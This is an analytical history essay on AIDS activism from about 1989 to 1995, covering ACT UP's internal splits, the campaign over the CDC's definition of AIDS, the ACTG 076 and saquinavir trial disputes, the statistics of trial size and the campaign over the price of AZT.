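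Some of the critics also believed, unfairly, that the treatment activists were not trying to get a wider range of people into trials. ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee had demanded broader trials in its Montréal agenda, and the proportion of people of colour in trials later rose. Technical changes could also help people who were not gay white men. Jonathan Wadleigh, an activist with haemophilia who attended ACT UP's meetings in Boston, fought a standard rule that kept people with raised liver enzymes out of trials. People with haemophilia often had raised enzymes, as did people who injected drugs.

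It was also hard to interest poorer communities in treatment activism. According to Epstein, Agosto-Rosario found that people in racial minority communities tended to see it as "an upper-middle class, white gay-boy thing to do". They had many other problems and were more open to activism about prevention and care. Agosto-Rosario translated information about treatments into Spanish to show them why it mattered.

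The treatment activists could also reply that access was worth little until there were effective drugs. In 1991, even excellent insurance would have gotten a patient only AZT and perhaps ddI, neither of which helped for long. Insurance became a matter of life and death for far more people in 1996, when the protease inhibitors arrived. Schulman told Pobric that some people could get the new drugs at once, but many could not, and many still couldn't in 2021.

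The fate of ACT UP's own members suggests how much access mattered, even for well-informed patients. The women with HIV in ACT UP belonged to one of the best-informed groups of patients in the country, but Schulman's book reports that all but one of them had died by 2001, while many of the men survived. Schulman told Szalavitz that the women were often poor, were sicker when they were diagnosed, and could not get benefits or experimental drugs. There were too few women to tell how much each factor contributed, and some probably died before anyone had an effective treatment.

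Critics further to the left did not think that staying in ACT UP would have solved this problem. In *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, written in spring 1993, Smith argued that both sides had shut out people of colour. In Smith's account, the treatment activists regarded their needs as fundamentally different from those of gay white men. The treatment activists' opponents said they wanted to organise poor women with HIV, but were often unwilling to work with the organisations that already served those women, which they criticised for taking government money. When 50,000 Haitians marched across the Brooklyn Bridge against immigration rules that discriminated against people with AIDS, ACT UP's organisers did not join them. If Smith was right, the charge about access applies to ACT UP as a whole, and the treatment activists had less reason to stay.

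### The campaign to change the definition of AIDS

Elbaz writes that by 1991 members of ACT UP had divided into "treatment activists" and "social activists". The treatment activists thought AIDS activism should be about the virus and faster research. The social activists believed nobody could end the epidemic without also confronting poverty, racism, sexism and homophobia. Harrington scorned this view. He wrote in his 1992 letter that he had joined a movement to save the lives of people with HIV, and might have gone elsewhere if he had known that some members had only "vague aspirations towards impossible Utopias".

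The critics' most important campaign had a specific and realistic goal, which was to get the CDC to change its definition of AIDS. The CDC had drawn up its list of qualifying illnesses largely from the infections doctors saw in gay men. Women with HIV often had other illnesses, such as pelvic inflammatory disease, and the CDC said it had no data to show that HIV caused them. It lacked the data partly because researchers had kept most women out of trials and had not given pelvic examinations to the few they let in.

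The CDC used the definition to count cases, but other agencies used it to decide whom to help. A woman could be too ill to work and still not officially have AIDS. ACT UP's slogan was "Women don't get AIDS, they just die from it." People without an AIDS diagnosis could not get certain disability payments from the Social Security Administration or services from New York City's AIDS agency.

Katrina Haslip was one of these women. She learned that she had HIV while she was in prison for picking pockets, and later founded a counselling and education programme for women prisoners with AIDS. Brick-Hezeau's *Who Gets a Say?* describes her in a New York hospital in November 1992, with another case of bacterial pneumonia and a CD4 count of only six. The CDC did not classify her as having AIDS.

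Haslip worked with Terry McGovern, a lawyer who had founded the HIV Law Project to represent poor people with the virus. They expected a suit against the CDC to fail, so they sued the Social Security Administration for relying on the CDC's definition. McGovern filed the lawsuit on 1 October 1990 and came to represent 19 people with HIV. That afternoon, she joined Haslip and about 30 other women with HIV on a bus, paid for by ACT UP, to a protest in Washington. *Litigating Risk* describes the suit as a chance to make the government defend itself in court. The Women's Caucus and other groups kept up a public campaign at the same time.

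Historians see this combination as the Women's Caucus's particular strength. *Divisions in a House Undivided* (Karsten, 2024) cites Emma Day's account of how the caucus borrowed a strategy of protest, publicity and lawsuits from the women's health movement. Its members knew a good deal about medicine but did not rely on persuading researchers in committees.

In 1992 the CDC considered expanding its definition of AIDS to include anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 200. This would have covered Haslip, but many activists thought it was not enough. A doctor who did not suspect HIV in a woman with cervical cancer would have no reason to order a CD4 count. The test could also be wrong, and some people became seriously ill with counts above 200. The activists wanted the CDC to add cervical cancer, recurrent bacterial pneumonia and tuberculosis of the lungs to its list of illnesses that define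 AIDS.

McGovern's clients were less sure. Several were dying, and many worried that arguing for a longer list would delay or prevent the change. McGovern found it very hard to decide how far to push when her clients would suffer from a mistake. They also had less and less say, because the CDC invited large AIDS organisations from Washington to its meetings instead of ACT UP's volunteers and the women with HIV. At one meeting, several members of ACT UP handcuffed themselves to the organisations' representatives. Professional advocates had pushed aside the people they were supposed to help, and the women accused the Treatment and Data Committee of doing much the same.

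The new definition took effect in January 1993 and included both the CD4 threshold and the three illnesses. Haslip died before she could benefit from it. She had sent a message from her deathbed to a CDC hearing: "This is only happening because of us, and you let us die."

This campaign is the best evidence for the charge that the treatment activists drew too sharp a line between medicine and politics. The medical definition of AIDS also affected whether people could pay their rent. Schulman told Szalavitz that changing it got women benefits and let them into trials of experimental drugs. The change also helped men, since the CD4 threshold applied to everyone. ACT UP and its allies won it after TAG's founders had left, so ACT UP could still win a technical argument without them.

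On the other hand, the women's campaign took four years, whereas patients could get ddI outside trials about a year and a half after activists proposed the parallel track. Schulman asks in her book whether ACT UP could have made so much progress on treatment with different people in front. Judging by the length of the women's campaign, she answers with "a resounding no". She argues that officials were much more willing to listen to white men. This partly defends the men's methods, because women could not simply have done the same thing. It also means that when the men left, the women lost members whom officials would listen to and could not easily replace them.

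The definition campaign had accountability problems too. Smith reports that when people of colour and some white members objected that one of its protests was racist, the organisers declared themselves an affinity group, which ended the debate. She also thought the new definition still left out thousands of people.

### The trial of AZT in pregnancy

The critics' position is harder to defend in the dispute over a trial called ACTG 076. The trial tested AZT against a placebo to see whether giving the drug to pregnant women with HIV would stop them from passing the virus to their babies. According to Elbaz, most of the women who enrolled were African-American.

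Some members of ACT UP, mainly white women from the Women's Caucus, called the trial "unethical" and "bad science". They objected mainly that it put the fetus before the woman. Researchers had shown little interest in how to treat women with HIV, and when they finally designed a trial for women, they measured what happened to the babies. The critics also pointed to a study suggesting that AZT could cause cancer. They had further reason to think that women came second because, as Brick-Hezeau notes, federal rules barred a pregnant woman from joining a study unless the father of the fetus consented.

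In March 1991 the critics confronted the trial's investigators at a meeting in Washington, which ended in chaos. Several African-American women helping to run the study denounced the critics, and black and Latino members of the Community Constituency Group called ACT UP racist. Harrington later wrote that women without HIV had presumed to tell women of colour who had it what to do. He said the group had taken up the concerns about the trial and tried to change it, but that the disruption had damaged ACT UP's credibility and demoralised treatment activists.

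Wolfe replied in April 1992 that people with HIV did not all agree about 076 or anything else. She denied that one committee in ACT UP took its direction from people with HIV while the others did not. She was right that having the virus did not settle the argument. But she and her allies had accused the treatment activists of speaking for people whose lives they did not share, and many black and Latino activists now thought the critics of 076 were doing the same.

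The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 1994. An estimated 25.5% of babies in the placebo group had HIV, compared with 8.3% in the AZT group. AZT prevented about one infection for every six women treated, more than any drug had prevented before.

This answered the objection that the trial was bad science, at least on its main question. It also weakened the contrast between the fetus's interests and the woman's, because many women with HIV wanted children and did not want to infect them. It is unclear whether the protesters hoped to stop the trial or to redesign it. If they had stopped it, doctors would have learned much later how to prevent thousands of infections.

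But the result did not show that AZT helped the women who took it. The trial enrolled women with CD4 counts above 200 and was designed to measure infection in their babies, not how long the mothers stayed well. HIV can become resistant to AZT, so a woman who took the drug to protect her baby might have found it less effective when she needed it herself. Researchers could find out whether this happened only by following the mothers for years.

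The worry about cancer also remained. About three-quarters of the babies in the placebo group escaped infection, so if doctors gave AZT to every pregnant woman with HIV, most of the babies exposed to it would gain nothing and would bear any long-term risk. The benefit was probably large enough to justify this, since HIV was so often fatal, but the trial ended when the babies were very young, so it could not measure the long-term risk.

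No trial result could show that researchers had their priorities right. The critics had asked why women with HIV got so much more attention when they were pregnant, and that was still a good question after 076 succeeded. They were wrong to dismiss the trial as bad science, but they had good reason to demand other trials that put women's own health first.

### Asking drug companies for money

When ACT UP debated Staley's requests for drug-company money in February 1992, his critics were concerned that an activist who wants a company's money has a reason not to embarrass it, even if he keeps none of the money. Staley could reply that patients needed the trials he wanted the companies to fund, and that somebody had to pay for them.

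ACT UP's history with Burroughs Wellcome made the request more sensitive. Staley and Harrington had once gone to the company to discuss the price of AZT, and it gave them a very nice lunch. Staley thought this was because it was afraid of protests. The price did not come down, so members of ACT UP occupied part of the company's headquarters and later disrupted the New York Stock Exchange. Three days after the second protest, the company cut the price. Members who remembered this might well have asked whether Staley would have been as willing to attack the company if he had been hoping for a donation.

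Elbaz says that TAG accepted $1 million from Burroughs Wellcome in 1992, and that this infuriated many members of ACT UP. He may be wrong about who received the money, since he also gets TAG's name wrong and puts the FDA protest in the wrong year. The recipient matters because a group that pays its staff with a company's money depends on that company far more than one that only helped find money for research.

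The critics had a stronger case on prices. The NIH required companies to charge a fair price for any drug they developed with its scientists, and companies wanted to end this rule. TAG had begun with a protest against the price of a drug, but Elbaz reports that it sided with the companies, arguing that profit was the best way to get them to do the research.

TAG had a reasonable argument for its new position: if the rule discouraged companies from working with the NIH, patients might get fewer drugs. Elbaz offers no evidence that donations influenced the position. But high prices do the most harm to people without insurance, so TAG was making a political choice as well as a medical one, and the people most likely to be hurt by it had no vote in TAG.

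## Did the insiders come to think like researchers? The dispute over saquinavir

In June 1994, TAG asked the FDA to hold back saquinavir, the first of a new class of AIDS drugs that many patients were waiting for. TAG's members had previously spent years demanding faster access to AIDS drugs. David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, met them the following month. In *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, Kessler (1994) recalled activists scaling the agency's building a few years earlier and found it "remarkable" that some were now urging him not to approve drugs too quickly.

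Many other activists were furious. Epstein reports that some thought colleagues like these had lost touch with patients and been "seduced by the aura of science". The saquinavir dispute is a good test of this charge of co-optation because TAG's position had clearly changed. It may have changed because TAG's members had spent too long with researchers, or because the drugs they had fought for had disappointed them.

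### Approval based on a CD4 count

A surrogate marker is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that researchers use in place of illness or death to judge a drug. Doctors accept a drug that lowers blood pressure, for example, without waiting to see whether it prevents strokes. In AIDS research the usual marker was the CD4 count, which can change within weeks of starting a drug.

A marker can predict illness well and still be a poor guide to whether a drug works. Someone with HIV and a low CD4 count is likely to fall ill soon, but a drug that adds a few cells may not delay the illness. The extra cells might not last, or the drug might do harm that the count does not measure. Kessler gave an example from heart disease. People who have certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so researchers expected drugs that suppressed those heartbeats to save lives, but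 in a trial, deaths among people taking the drugs rose by 250%. A marker can also make a good drug look useless. A treatment for a rare immune disorder in children had no detectable effect on the expected laboratory measures, but after a year the children had clearly had fewer infections.

The FDA issued its final rule on accelerated approval in December 1992. The rule lets a company sell a drug for a serious or life-threatening disease if it shows that the drug affects a surrogate marker "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then complete confirmatory trials that measure the benefit itself, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail. Unlike the parallel track, accelerated approval allows any doctor to prescribe the drug and the company to charge for it.

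The FDA modelled the rule on its handling of ddI. In April 1991, Bristol-Myers applied for approval using early trials in 170 adults and 98 children, which had no comparison group. The FDA wanted better evidence, so it took what Kessler called "a highly unorthodox peek" at CD4 counts in an unfinished trial. Researchers had randomly assigned the participants, all long-term AZT users, to stay on AZT or switch to ddI. *Access versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996) reports that counts kept falling in those who stayed on AZT and rose by about 15 cells in those who switched. The FDA approved ddI that October and warned the company that it would withdraw the drug if the expected benefit did not appear. By the following April, Bristol-Myers had persuasive evidence that ddI helped patients.

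### Why confidence in CD4 counts fell

The next drug, ddC, went much less well. The FDA approved it in June 1992, six months before the final rule on accelerated approval, but the agency had published a draft of the rule in April and was already following the same policy. Kessler counted both ddI and ddC as accelerated approvals, and Harrington calls ddC the first official one.

Harrington was the community's representative on the FDA committee that considered ddC. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, a collection of TAG's documents on the later dispute, Harrington (2001) recalls that activists met in a hotel room the night before the hearing and argued about the drug for a long time. He had seen no evidence that it was safe and effective. The only solid trial had found twice as many deaths in the first year among people taking ddC alone as among those taking AZT. The case for combining the two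 drugs rested on a small trial that divided its participants among six groups. But most of the activists wanted ddC approved, and Harrington decided his job was to represent them. He voted against ddC on its own and for its use with AZT.

The activists had a practical reason to want ddC approved. Thousands of people were already taking it from underground suppliers, and when the FDA tested their pills, some contained no drug and others contained ten times the recommended dose. An overdose could permanently damage the nerves. Approval at least gave patients a pill with a known dose.

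In 1993, however, an ACTG trial found that people who had already taken AZT did no better overall on AZT and ddC together than on either drug alone. The combination was also 50% more toxic. Harrington says that Roche, the maker of ddC, never ran the follow-up studies it had promised. This is slightly unfair, since he himself wrote in February 1995 that one of Roche's saquinavir trials would also test ddC, though ddC had been on sale for more than two and a half years by then.

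The Concorde trial damaged confidence in the CD4 count. It enrolled 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Half started AZT immediately, and the other half took a placebo, generally starting AZT only when they became ill. In the first three months, the typical CD4 count rose by about 20 cells in the immediate group and fell by about 9 in the deferred group, and the gap lasted. But the people who started early did not stay healthier, as they should have if the count were a good surrogate marker. After three years, 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died.

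Concorde showed that a lasting rise in CD4 cells could bring no lasting benefit. The American trial that had encouraged early treatment in 1989 had followed people for only about a year. Concorde did not show that AZT was useless, because the people who waited could take it once they needed it.

At the meeting with Kessler in July 1994, Gregg Gonsalves of TAG presented the statistician Thomas Fleming's analysis of 16 randomised trials of AZT and similar drugs. A rise in CD4 counts went together with longer survival in only two of the trials, and overall the counts predicted survival correctly about half the time. Gonsalves compared this to tossing a coin. The comparison may understate the value of CD4 counts, because some of the trials were probably too small to detect a modest improvement in survival. If so, TAG had another reason to want bigger trials.

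### TAG's letter to the FDA

Saquinavir was a protease inhibitor, a drug that blocks an enzyme HIV needs to finish making working copies of itself. AZT, ddI and ddC act at an earlier stage, so protease inhibitors offered a second way to attack the virus.

Harrington had doubts about saquinavir from the start. In 1992 he was on the ACTG committee planning a trial of it. Only about 4% of each dose seemed to reach the bloodstream, and Roche had not tested how much of the drug people could tolerate. He worried that too low a dose would be weak and might let the virus become resistant. When he kept asking about this, Thomas Merigan, the committee's chair, and Ann Collier, who would lead the trial, went into the hallway with Roche's representative to look at some papers. They came back and said the dose was fine. The statistician who reviewed the plan warned that the trial could not detect a moderate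 effect, but the ACTG ran it anyway.

The results came out on 31 May 1994. All the participants had taken AZT before and started with between 50 and 300 CD4 cells.

| Result after 24 weeks | AZT, ddC and saquinavir | AZT and saquinavir | AZT and ddC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD4 count had risen by 25 cells or 25% | 63% | 53% | 33% |
| CD4 count was back at its starting level | 31% | 37% | 55% |
| Major clinical events | 1 | 6 | 4 |
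| Deaths | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The three-drug combination had the best effect on CD4 counts, but eleven major events among about 300 people were far too few to show whether it kept anyone healthy. The ACTG urged caution in its own summary. Only about 100 people had taken the combination, but Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval.

Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler* (1994), dated 16 June, asked Kessler not to invite an application until the FDA, its advisers, the company and people with AIDS had discussed it. Four of the eight signers were from TAG, and the others were from Gay Men's Health Crisis, the AIDS Action Council and AIDS Action Baltimore. They argued that too few kinds of patients had taken saquinavir for too short a time to know whether it was safe, and that nobody had tested whether CD4 counts were a good guide to how well this new class of drug worked. They also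 feared that once saquinavir was on the market, researchers might feel ethically obliged to compare every later protease inhibitor with it, even though nobody knew whether it worked.

They proposed a large simple trial instead. It would randomly assign people with fewer than 500 CD4 cells to one of two doses of saquinavir or to a placebo. Everyone in the trial could also take AZT or any similar drug they chose. People who had run out of standard treatments, or who had fewer than 50 CD4 cells, could get saquinavir through a separate scheme. A TAG co-founder wrote in POZ that the group's first estimate was 18,000 participants. BioWorld, a trade publication, called this the largest AIDS trial ever, and Time's *Let’s Not Be Too Hasty* reported that it would last two to five years.

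### The arguments for and against waiting

*TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) reports that Martin Delaney of Project Inform led the opposition, joined by members of ACT UP and of ACT UP/Golden Gate in San Francisco. Delaney wanted the FDA to approve protease inhibitors as quickly as possible, even if nobody would really know how well they worked. His group circulated a statement saying that it would be "a major step backward" to slow accelerated approval over questions about how best to use the drugs. An unsigned flyer at an ACT UP meeting called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". According to Harrington, Roche helped spread the anger by faxing TAG's letter to scores of activist groups.

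Delaney's strongest argument was that some patients would die before a large trial ended. He believed people with a life-threatening illness should be able to take more risks than other patients. Jeff Getty of ACT UP/Golden Gate said his medicine cabinet had a space that he had expected to fill with a protease inhibitor by November. Someone in his position had more to gain from taking an uncertain drug that year than from waiting until 1997 for a proven one.

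TAG could answer that the sickest patients would get saquinavir outside the trial. But experimental drugs mostly reached people with good doctors. Kessler said 85% of those who took d4T, another AIDS drug, before its approval were white. Activists from the rural South told him the nearest doctor who would prescribe an experimental drug was a day's journey away. Once the FDA approved a drug, any doctor could prescribe it and insurers were more likely to pay. This was probably the best argument for early approval, because a scheme for unapproved drugs could not easily make access more equal.

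TAG also claimed to be defending people without good doctors. The co-founder, who admitted to being a well-informed gay white man with an experienced doctor, wrote in POZ that hardly anyone in New York's Medicaid clinics was taking a combination of drugs. Doctors there gave patients AZT until they could no longer tolerate it or died. ddI, ddC and d4T were all on the market, but most doctors would not prescribe them until a trial showed a clear benefit. The social activists in ACT UP had accused TAG's founders of caring only about patients who already had access to medicine, and TAG was now accusing its own opponents of much the same thing.

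TAG also argued that a bad drug could leave people worse off. The letter described a "deadly double bind". If saquinavir worked and people refused it for lack of evidence, they would lose months or years of life. If it did not work, those who took it would waste money and time, and might be harmed. In a 2004 interview with Frontline, Delaney said he was glad that activists had won early access, but that it had made it harder to learn how well drugs worked, especially in the sickest patients.

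### How many people a trial needs

The two sides also disagreed about whether it was worth running a trial large enough to detect a drug's slight benefit.

Before a trial starts, researchers decide how often they are willing to be wrong. With "5% significance", a drug that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. With "80% power", a drug that has the effect they are looking for has an 80% chance of showing it. If p₁ is the proportion of people who die without the drug and p₂ the proportion who die with it, each group then needs about this many people:

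n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference in death rates, so detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times as many people.

| Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | People needed in each group |
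|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 10% | 8% | About 3,200 |

A drug that cuts deaths from 10% to 8% is weak, but it would save 20 lives among every 1,000 people who took it. A trial with 200 people in each group would have only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting that benefit. When such a trial finds no difference, nobody can tell whether the drug is useless, slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

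TAG thought this had already happened with the drugs after AZT. The first AZT trial could be small because far more people died on placebo than on AZT. Later trials compared new drugs with AZT instead of a placebo. Researchers should therefore have expected smaller differences and enrolled more people, but they generally didn't. The TAG co-founder wrote in POZ that most of these trials could detect only a drug at least 50% better than AZT.

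Roche was planning to repeat the mistake. By February 1995, one of its saquinavir trials had about 300 people in each of three groups. Roche expected 25% of those taking ddC alone to develop AIDS or die within a year, and designed the trial to detect a fall to 12%. Harrington pointed out that ddI, the only drug to have shown a benefit in similar patients, had reduced the risk by just 15%. If saquinavir did as well as ddI, the proportion would fall to about 21%, and by the formula Roche would need roughly 2,000 people per group to detect the difference. With 300, it would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

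The same formula may explain TAG's figure of 18,000 people. TAG wanted to compare two doses with a placebo, and to look separately at people with high and low CD4 counts. That makes six groups, with 3,000 people in each if the groups were equal.

But the arithmetic also supported TAG's opponents, because a very large trial is most useful for a weak drug, and patients were hoping for a strong one. Kessler reported that some people saw little point in huge trials until better drugs came along, since small trials would be enough to show that those worked. The TAG co-founder in POZ replied that a strong drug might be years away, and that several weak ones might add up to something in the meantime. Nobody could settle this in 1994 without knowing how good the protease inhibitors were.

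A practical objection to TAG's trial was that protease inhibitors were hard to make and in short supply. When Roche finally offered saquinavir to patients outside its trials, it planned to supply 4,000 people and considered choosing them by lottery. TAG's trial would have needed enough for about 12,000.

### Saquinavir's approval

In September 1994 the FDA held a two-day public meeting on accelerated approval, where TAG was clearly in the minority. TAG told the committee that it supported accelerated approval, provided that companies kept their side of the bargain. It no longer asked for a large trial to come first. It would support a protease inhibitor if the company had:

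- begun trials that were likely to show whether the drug prolonged health or life
- shown good effects on both CD4 counts and the amount of virus in the blood
- collected enough information on side effects
- given the drug to patients who could not join a trial.

Harrington says that Roche doubled the size of one of its two main trials to about 3,000 people in response to TAG's demands. In November 1995 he told the FDA's advisers that the company had substantially met the four conditions, although it had opened its scheme for other patients too late to provide any safety data for the hearing. TAG supported approving saquinavir in combination and on its own, but the committee endorsed only combinations. When the FDA approved the drug in December, Kessler told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that it was "the fastest approval of any AIDS drug so far".

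Saquinavir turned out to be the weakest protease inhibitor, and the dose was too low. Two much stronger drugs, ritonavir and indinavir, followed within about three months. Harrington argues that if saquinavir had gone on sale in 1994, thousands of people would have taken it while there was nothing better, and their virus would have become resistant to it and often to the stronger drugs as well. A later ACTG trial supports this. It enrolled 72 people who had taken saquinavir for an average of about two years. Some switched to indinavir, some switched to a better form of saquinavir, and the rest stayed on the old form. After eight weeks, the amount of virus had not fallen even fivefold in any group, so the ACTG stopped the trial.

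TAG deserves only part of the credit for the delay. FDA officials told the group that they had already warned Roche it was applying too soon, and a TAG co-founder admitted in POZ that the letter had not been necessary. The letter also did not mention resistance. TAG knew about the low dose in 1995 and asked for a prominent warning about resistance, but it still supported approval. In 1997, Harrington reasonably criticized Roche for rushing the drug to market at that dose, but TAG had helped Roche do so.

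### Spencer Cox and the ritonavir trial

Spencer Cox studied theatre and literature, then moved to New York in 1989 to become an actor. He joined ACT UP the same year and later helped found TAG. In the summer of 1994, Barron's, a financial weekly, put his picture beside the headline "Do We Have Too Many Drugs for AIDS?", which was not what he had said. Harrington writes that for a few weeks Cox was the most hated AIDS activist in America.

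Cox then helped lead the design of Abbott's trial of ritonavir. Like the trial TAG had proposed for saquinavir, it randomly assigned people to the drug or a placebo and let them keep taking AZT or similar drugs. Nobody had to give up treatment to take part, so the placebo was much easier to defend. The trial also measured illness and death instead of relying on a marker.

The trial enrolled 1,090 people with 100 or fewer CD4 cells. Over about seven months, 38% of those on placebo developed an AIDS illness or died, compared with 22% of those on ritonavir. Harrington says the drug halved the risk of death over six months. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval almost immediately. Indinavir reached the market a few weeks later with only accelerated approval, because Merck did not yet have such results.

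The trial supports TAG's view that a company could measure illness and death without keeping a good drug from patients for years. It also suggests that TAG's opponents were right about how large a trial needed to be. By the formula above, detecting an effect as large as ritonavir's takes only about 130 people per group, so an 18,000-person trial would have been unnecessary for ritonavir, though it might have revealed more about saquinavir. Ritonavir was also easier to test because the trial's participants were so ill. Healthier people have fewer illnesses and deaths to count, so a trial of early treatment would have needed more people or more time.

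The opponents' trust in laboratory markers also looks better in hindsight. In many people who took the new drugs, the amount of virus in the blood, or "viral load", fell by 99% or more. Viral load proved a much better marker than the CD4 count, and the FDA later accepted it as grounds for even full approval of HIV drugs. But researchers needed trials that counted illness and death to learn that viral load was reliable.

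### Reforming accelerated approval

At the July 1994 meeting, Cox had suggested fining companies that did not complete their confirmatory trials. Kessler doubted that the FDA had the authority. The agency could in theory withdraw a drug, but Harrington thought it never would unless the side effects were appalling, because patients would be relying on it. A company whose drug was already selling therefore had little reason to finish its trials quickly.

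Congress dealt with this in 2022, after similar delays with drugs for cancer and other diseases. A law signed that December lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug gets accelerated approval. It also requires companies to pursue the trial diligently and report on progress every six months, and gives the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. TAG had asked in 1994 for confirmatory trials to be under way at the time of approval. This suggests that the group had identified a real weakness in the system, though it does not show that TAG influenced the law.

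### Whether TAG had been co-opted

Epstein interviewed activists and researchers in 1993 and 1994, and found "little or no evidence" that the insiders had "in any fundamental sense" been co-opted. But he thought they had more faith in controlled trials than before, and less interest in alternative remedies. Many called their earlier objections to placebos naive. Epstein doubted that anyone could sit on the NIH's committees for years without moving closer to the researchers' view of the world.

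The idea of a large simple trial came partly from researchers. In 1992 Rebecca Smith of ACT UP and several scientists, including the British statistician Richard Peto, wrote an article calling for such trials in HIV. Two years later she helped write TAG's report for the FDA meeting. TAG's members would probably not have proposed an 18,000-person trial if they had never worked with statisticians.

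However, they had cared whether drugs worked before they had seats on committees. In May 1989, Jim Eigo told a government panel that ACT UP did not want to abolish drug regulation and "risk flooding the market with safe, but ineffective, AIDS drugs". The timing also suggests that they learned from experience. Harrington had been attending the ACTG's meetings for more than two years when he voted for ddC against his own judgement. After ddC and early AZT had failed in trials, and his former lover had died of AIDS in early 1994, he changed his approach and no longer felt like "going along with majority sentiment".

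Failed drugs cannot be the whole explanation, because Delaney had seen the same failures and drew the opposite conclusion. Access to officials cannot be the whole explanation either. If access had turned activists into cautious researchers, it should have changed Delaney, who was as much an insider as anyone in TAG. He had known Fauci for years and had discussed drug approval with the president's lawyer.

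Critics are co-opted when they come to serve an institution's aims instead of their own, not merely when they agree with experts. TAG's proposal suited none of the institutions it dealt with. Roche wanted quick approval and smaller trials. The FDA had built its new policy around surrogate markers, and Harrington recalled that its staff looked shocked. The ACTG had run the small trial that TAG was calling inadequate. TAG mostly agreed with statisticians, who had been complaining about such trials themselves.

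Epstein saw activists like these moving towards what Feinstein had called the "fastidious" view of trials, which puts clean data first. That view fits their new respect for placebos and hard evidence, but not the large simple trial they proposed, which would admit almost anyone and let people take their other medicines. Activists had been demanding both since 1989. TAG had kept these pragmatic entry rules but become stricter about what the trial had to prove.

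The evidence therefore favours Epstein's conclusion on this dispute. TAG had adopted some of the researchers' methods because its members wanted to know which drugs would keep people alive. It was weaker on accountability, because TAG and its allies sent the letter without consulting other activists widely. Harrington later called this a mistake. He thought that talking to people first might have helped more of them understand that TAG was not trying to end accelerated approval.

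## Did the insider wing need the protest wing?

During 1992, TAG's members came to think that protests had stopped working. Staley and Harrington's lunch at Burroughs Wellcome gives a reason to doubt this. According to Schneps Media, Staley thought the company welcomed them warmly because it feared a protest. If negotiators get concessions only while others threaten disruption, TAG depended on the protesters it had left behind in ACT UP. The 1989 campaign over AZT's price is a good test, because activists tried both meetings and disruption on the same company within a few months.

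### The campaign over the price of AZT

Burroughs Wellcome had already lowered the price once, by 20% in December 1987. The Los Angeles Times article *Maker of Only AIDS Drug Cuts Price 20%* reported that the company credited cheaper production and planned no further cuts. The lunch did not change that plan. In April 1989, Staley and three others entered the company's North Carolina headquarters and used steel plates to seal themselves inside an office. They demanded a cut of at least 25% and subsidies for people on low incomes, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The Front Page (1989), a Raleigh newspaper, reported that sheriff's deputies broke through a wall within an hour to remove them; the price did not change.

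In August, findings in favour of early treatment greatly expanded the market for AZT, and its price became a national issue. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Groups Urge Firm to Lower AZT Price* reported that Fauci had urged doctors at a meeting to apply "pressure" to lower the cost, and that the New York Times had run an editorial headed "AZT's Inhuman Cost". Sixteen AIDS organisations joined Martin Delaney in calling for a substantial cut. Congressman Henry Waxman scheduled hearings for October, and government lawyers considered using an old law that would let another firm make AZT more cheaply despite the patent.

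Activists from several organisations met the company again on 5 September. In an interview republished by the Paul Rudolph Institute, one of them, evidently Staley, recalled offering to cancel a demonstration outside the New York Stock Exchange if the company lowered its price first. The company refused. On 14 September, seven activists dressed as traders entered the Exchange with fake badges. Five of them chained themselves to a balcony, unrolled a banner reading "Sell Wellcome" and drowned out the opening bell with foghorns. About 1,000 people protested on Wall Street, according to POZ's *All in Good Time*. Four days later, on 18 September, the company announced a 20% price cut.

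The order of events suggests that disruption worked where talking had failed, although the April occupation was also disruptive and no price cut followed it. The biggest change between April and September was in the market for AZT. The company told the Los Angeles Times that it expected many more patients, which reduced its financial risk, and that production had become cheaper. The company was unlikely to admit giving in to protesters, so its explanation proves little by itself. But two weeks before the protest, Samuel Isaly, a health care consultant, had told the same newspaper that "the next move will be a 20% price cut" because a lower price would increase demand.

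Isaly's reasoning was plausible. Analysts estimated that about 80% of AZT's price was gross profit, so the company made about $80 on every $100 of sales. After a 20% price cut, it would make about $60 on the same amount of the drug. The cut would therefore increase its profit if it sold over a third more AZT than it would have at the old price. A federal programme that helped patients pay for the drug was about to run out of money, and the AIDS organisations argued that Congress would not renew it without a substantial price cut. The company may have gained more by keeping those patients as customers than it lost by lowering the price.

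Staley, who organised the Stock Exchange protest, called it "the last push" and said that ACT UP took almost all the credit for a coalition's work. He had reason to exaggerate the protest's importance, so his account is good evidence that the other pressures mattered. The company might well have cut the price before Waxman's hearings even without the protest, which may have brought the decision forward by a few weeks.

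Patients also saved more from new research than from the price cut. The company said its two price cuts and the lower doses in recent studies had together reduced the cost of treatment by more than 70% since 1987. Two cuts of 20% lower the price by 36%, so the new doses must have been less than half the old ones.

The campaign may also have affected other companies. In February 1990, Pfizer set the American price of fluconazole, a drug for fungal infections, at 20% to 30% below the European price. Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer Lowers Price of AIDS Drug, Will Provide Some Free* (1990) reported that the company hoped to win customers and avoid the controversy over AIDS drug prices. Blackwell's *Company to offer AIDS treatment free to children* (1989) reported that Burroughs Wellcome had also begun offering free AZT to children with HIV. These decisions suggest that companies had started to worry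 about how their prices looked, which would have been less likely without a very public campaign.

Staley both attended the meetings and organised the protests. The AZT campaign therefore supports the view that negotiators do better when they can threaten a protest, but the AZT negotiators did not need a separate group to make the threat.

### Why ACT UP declined

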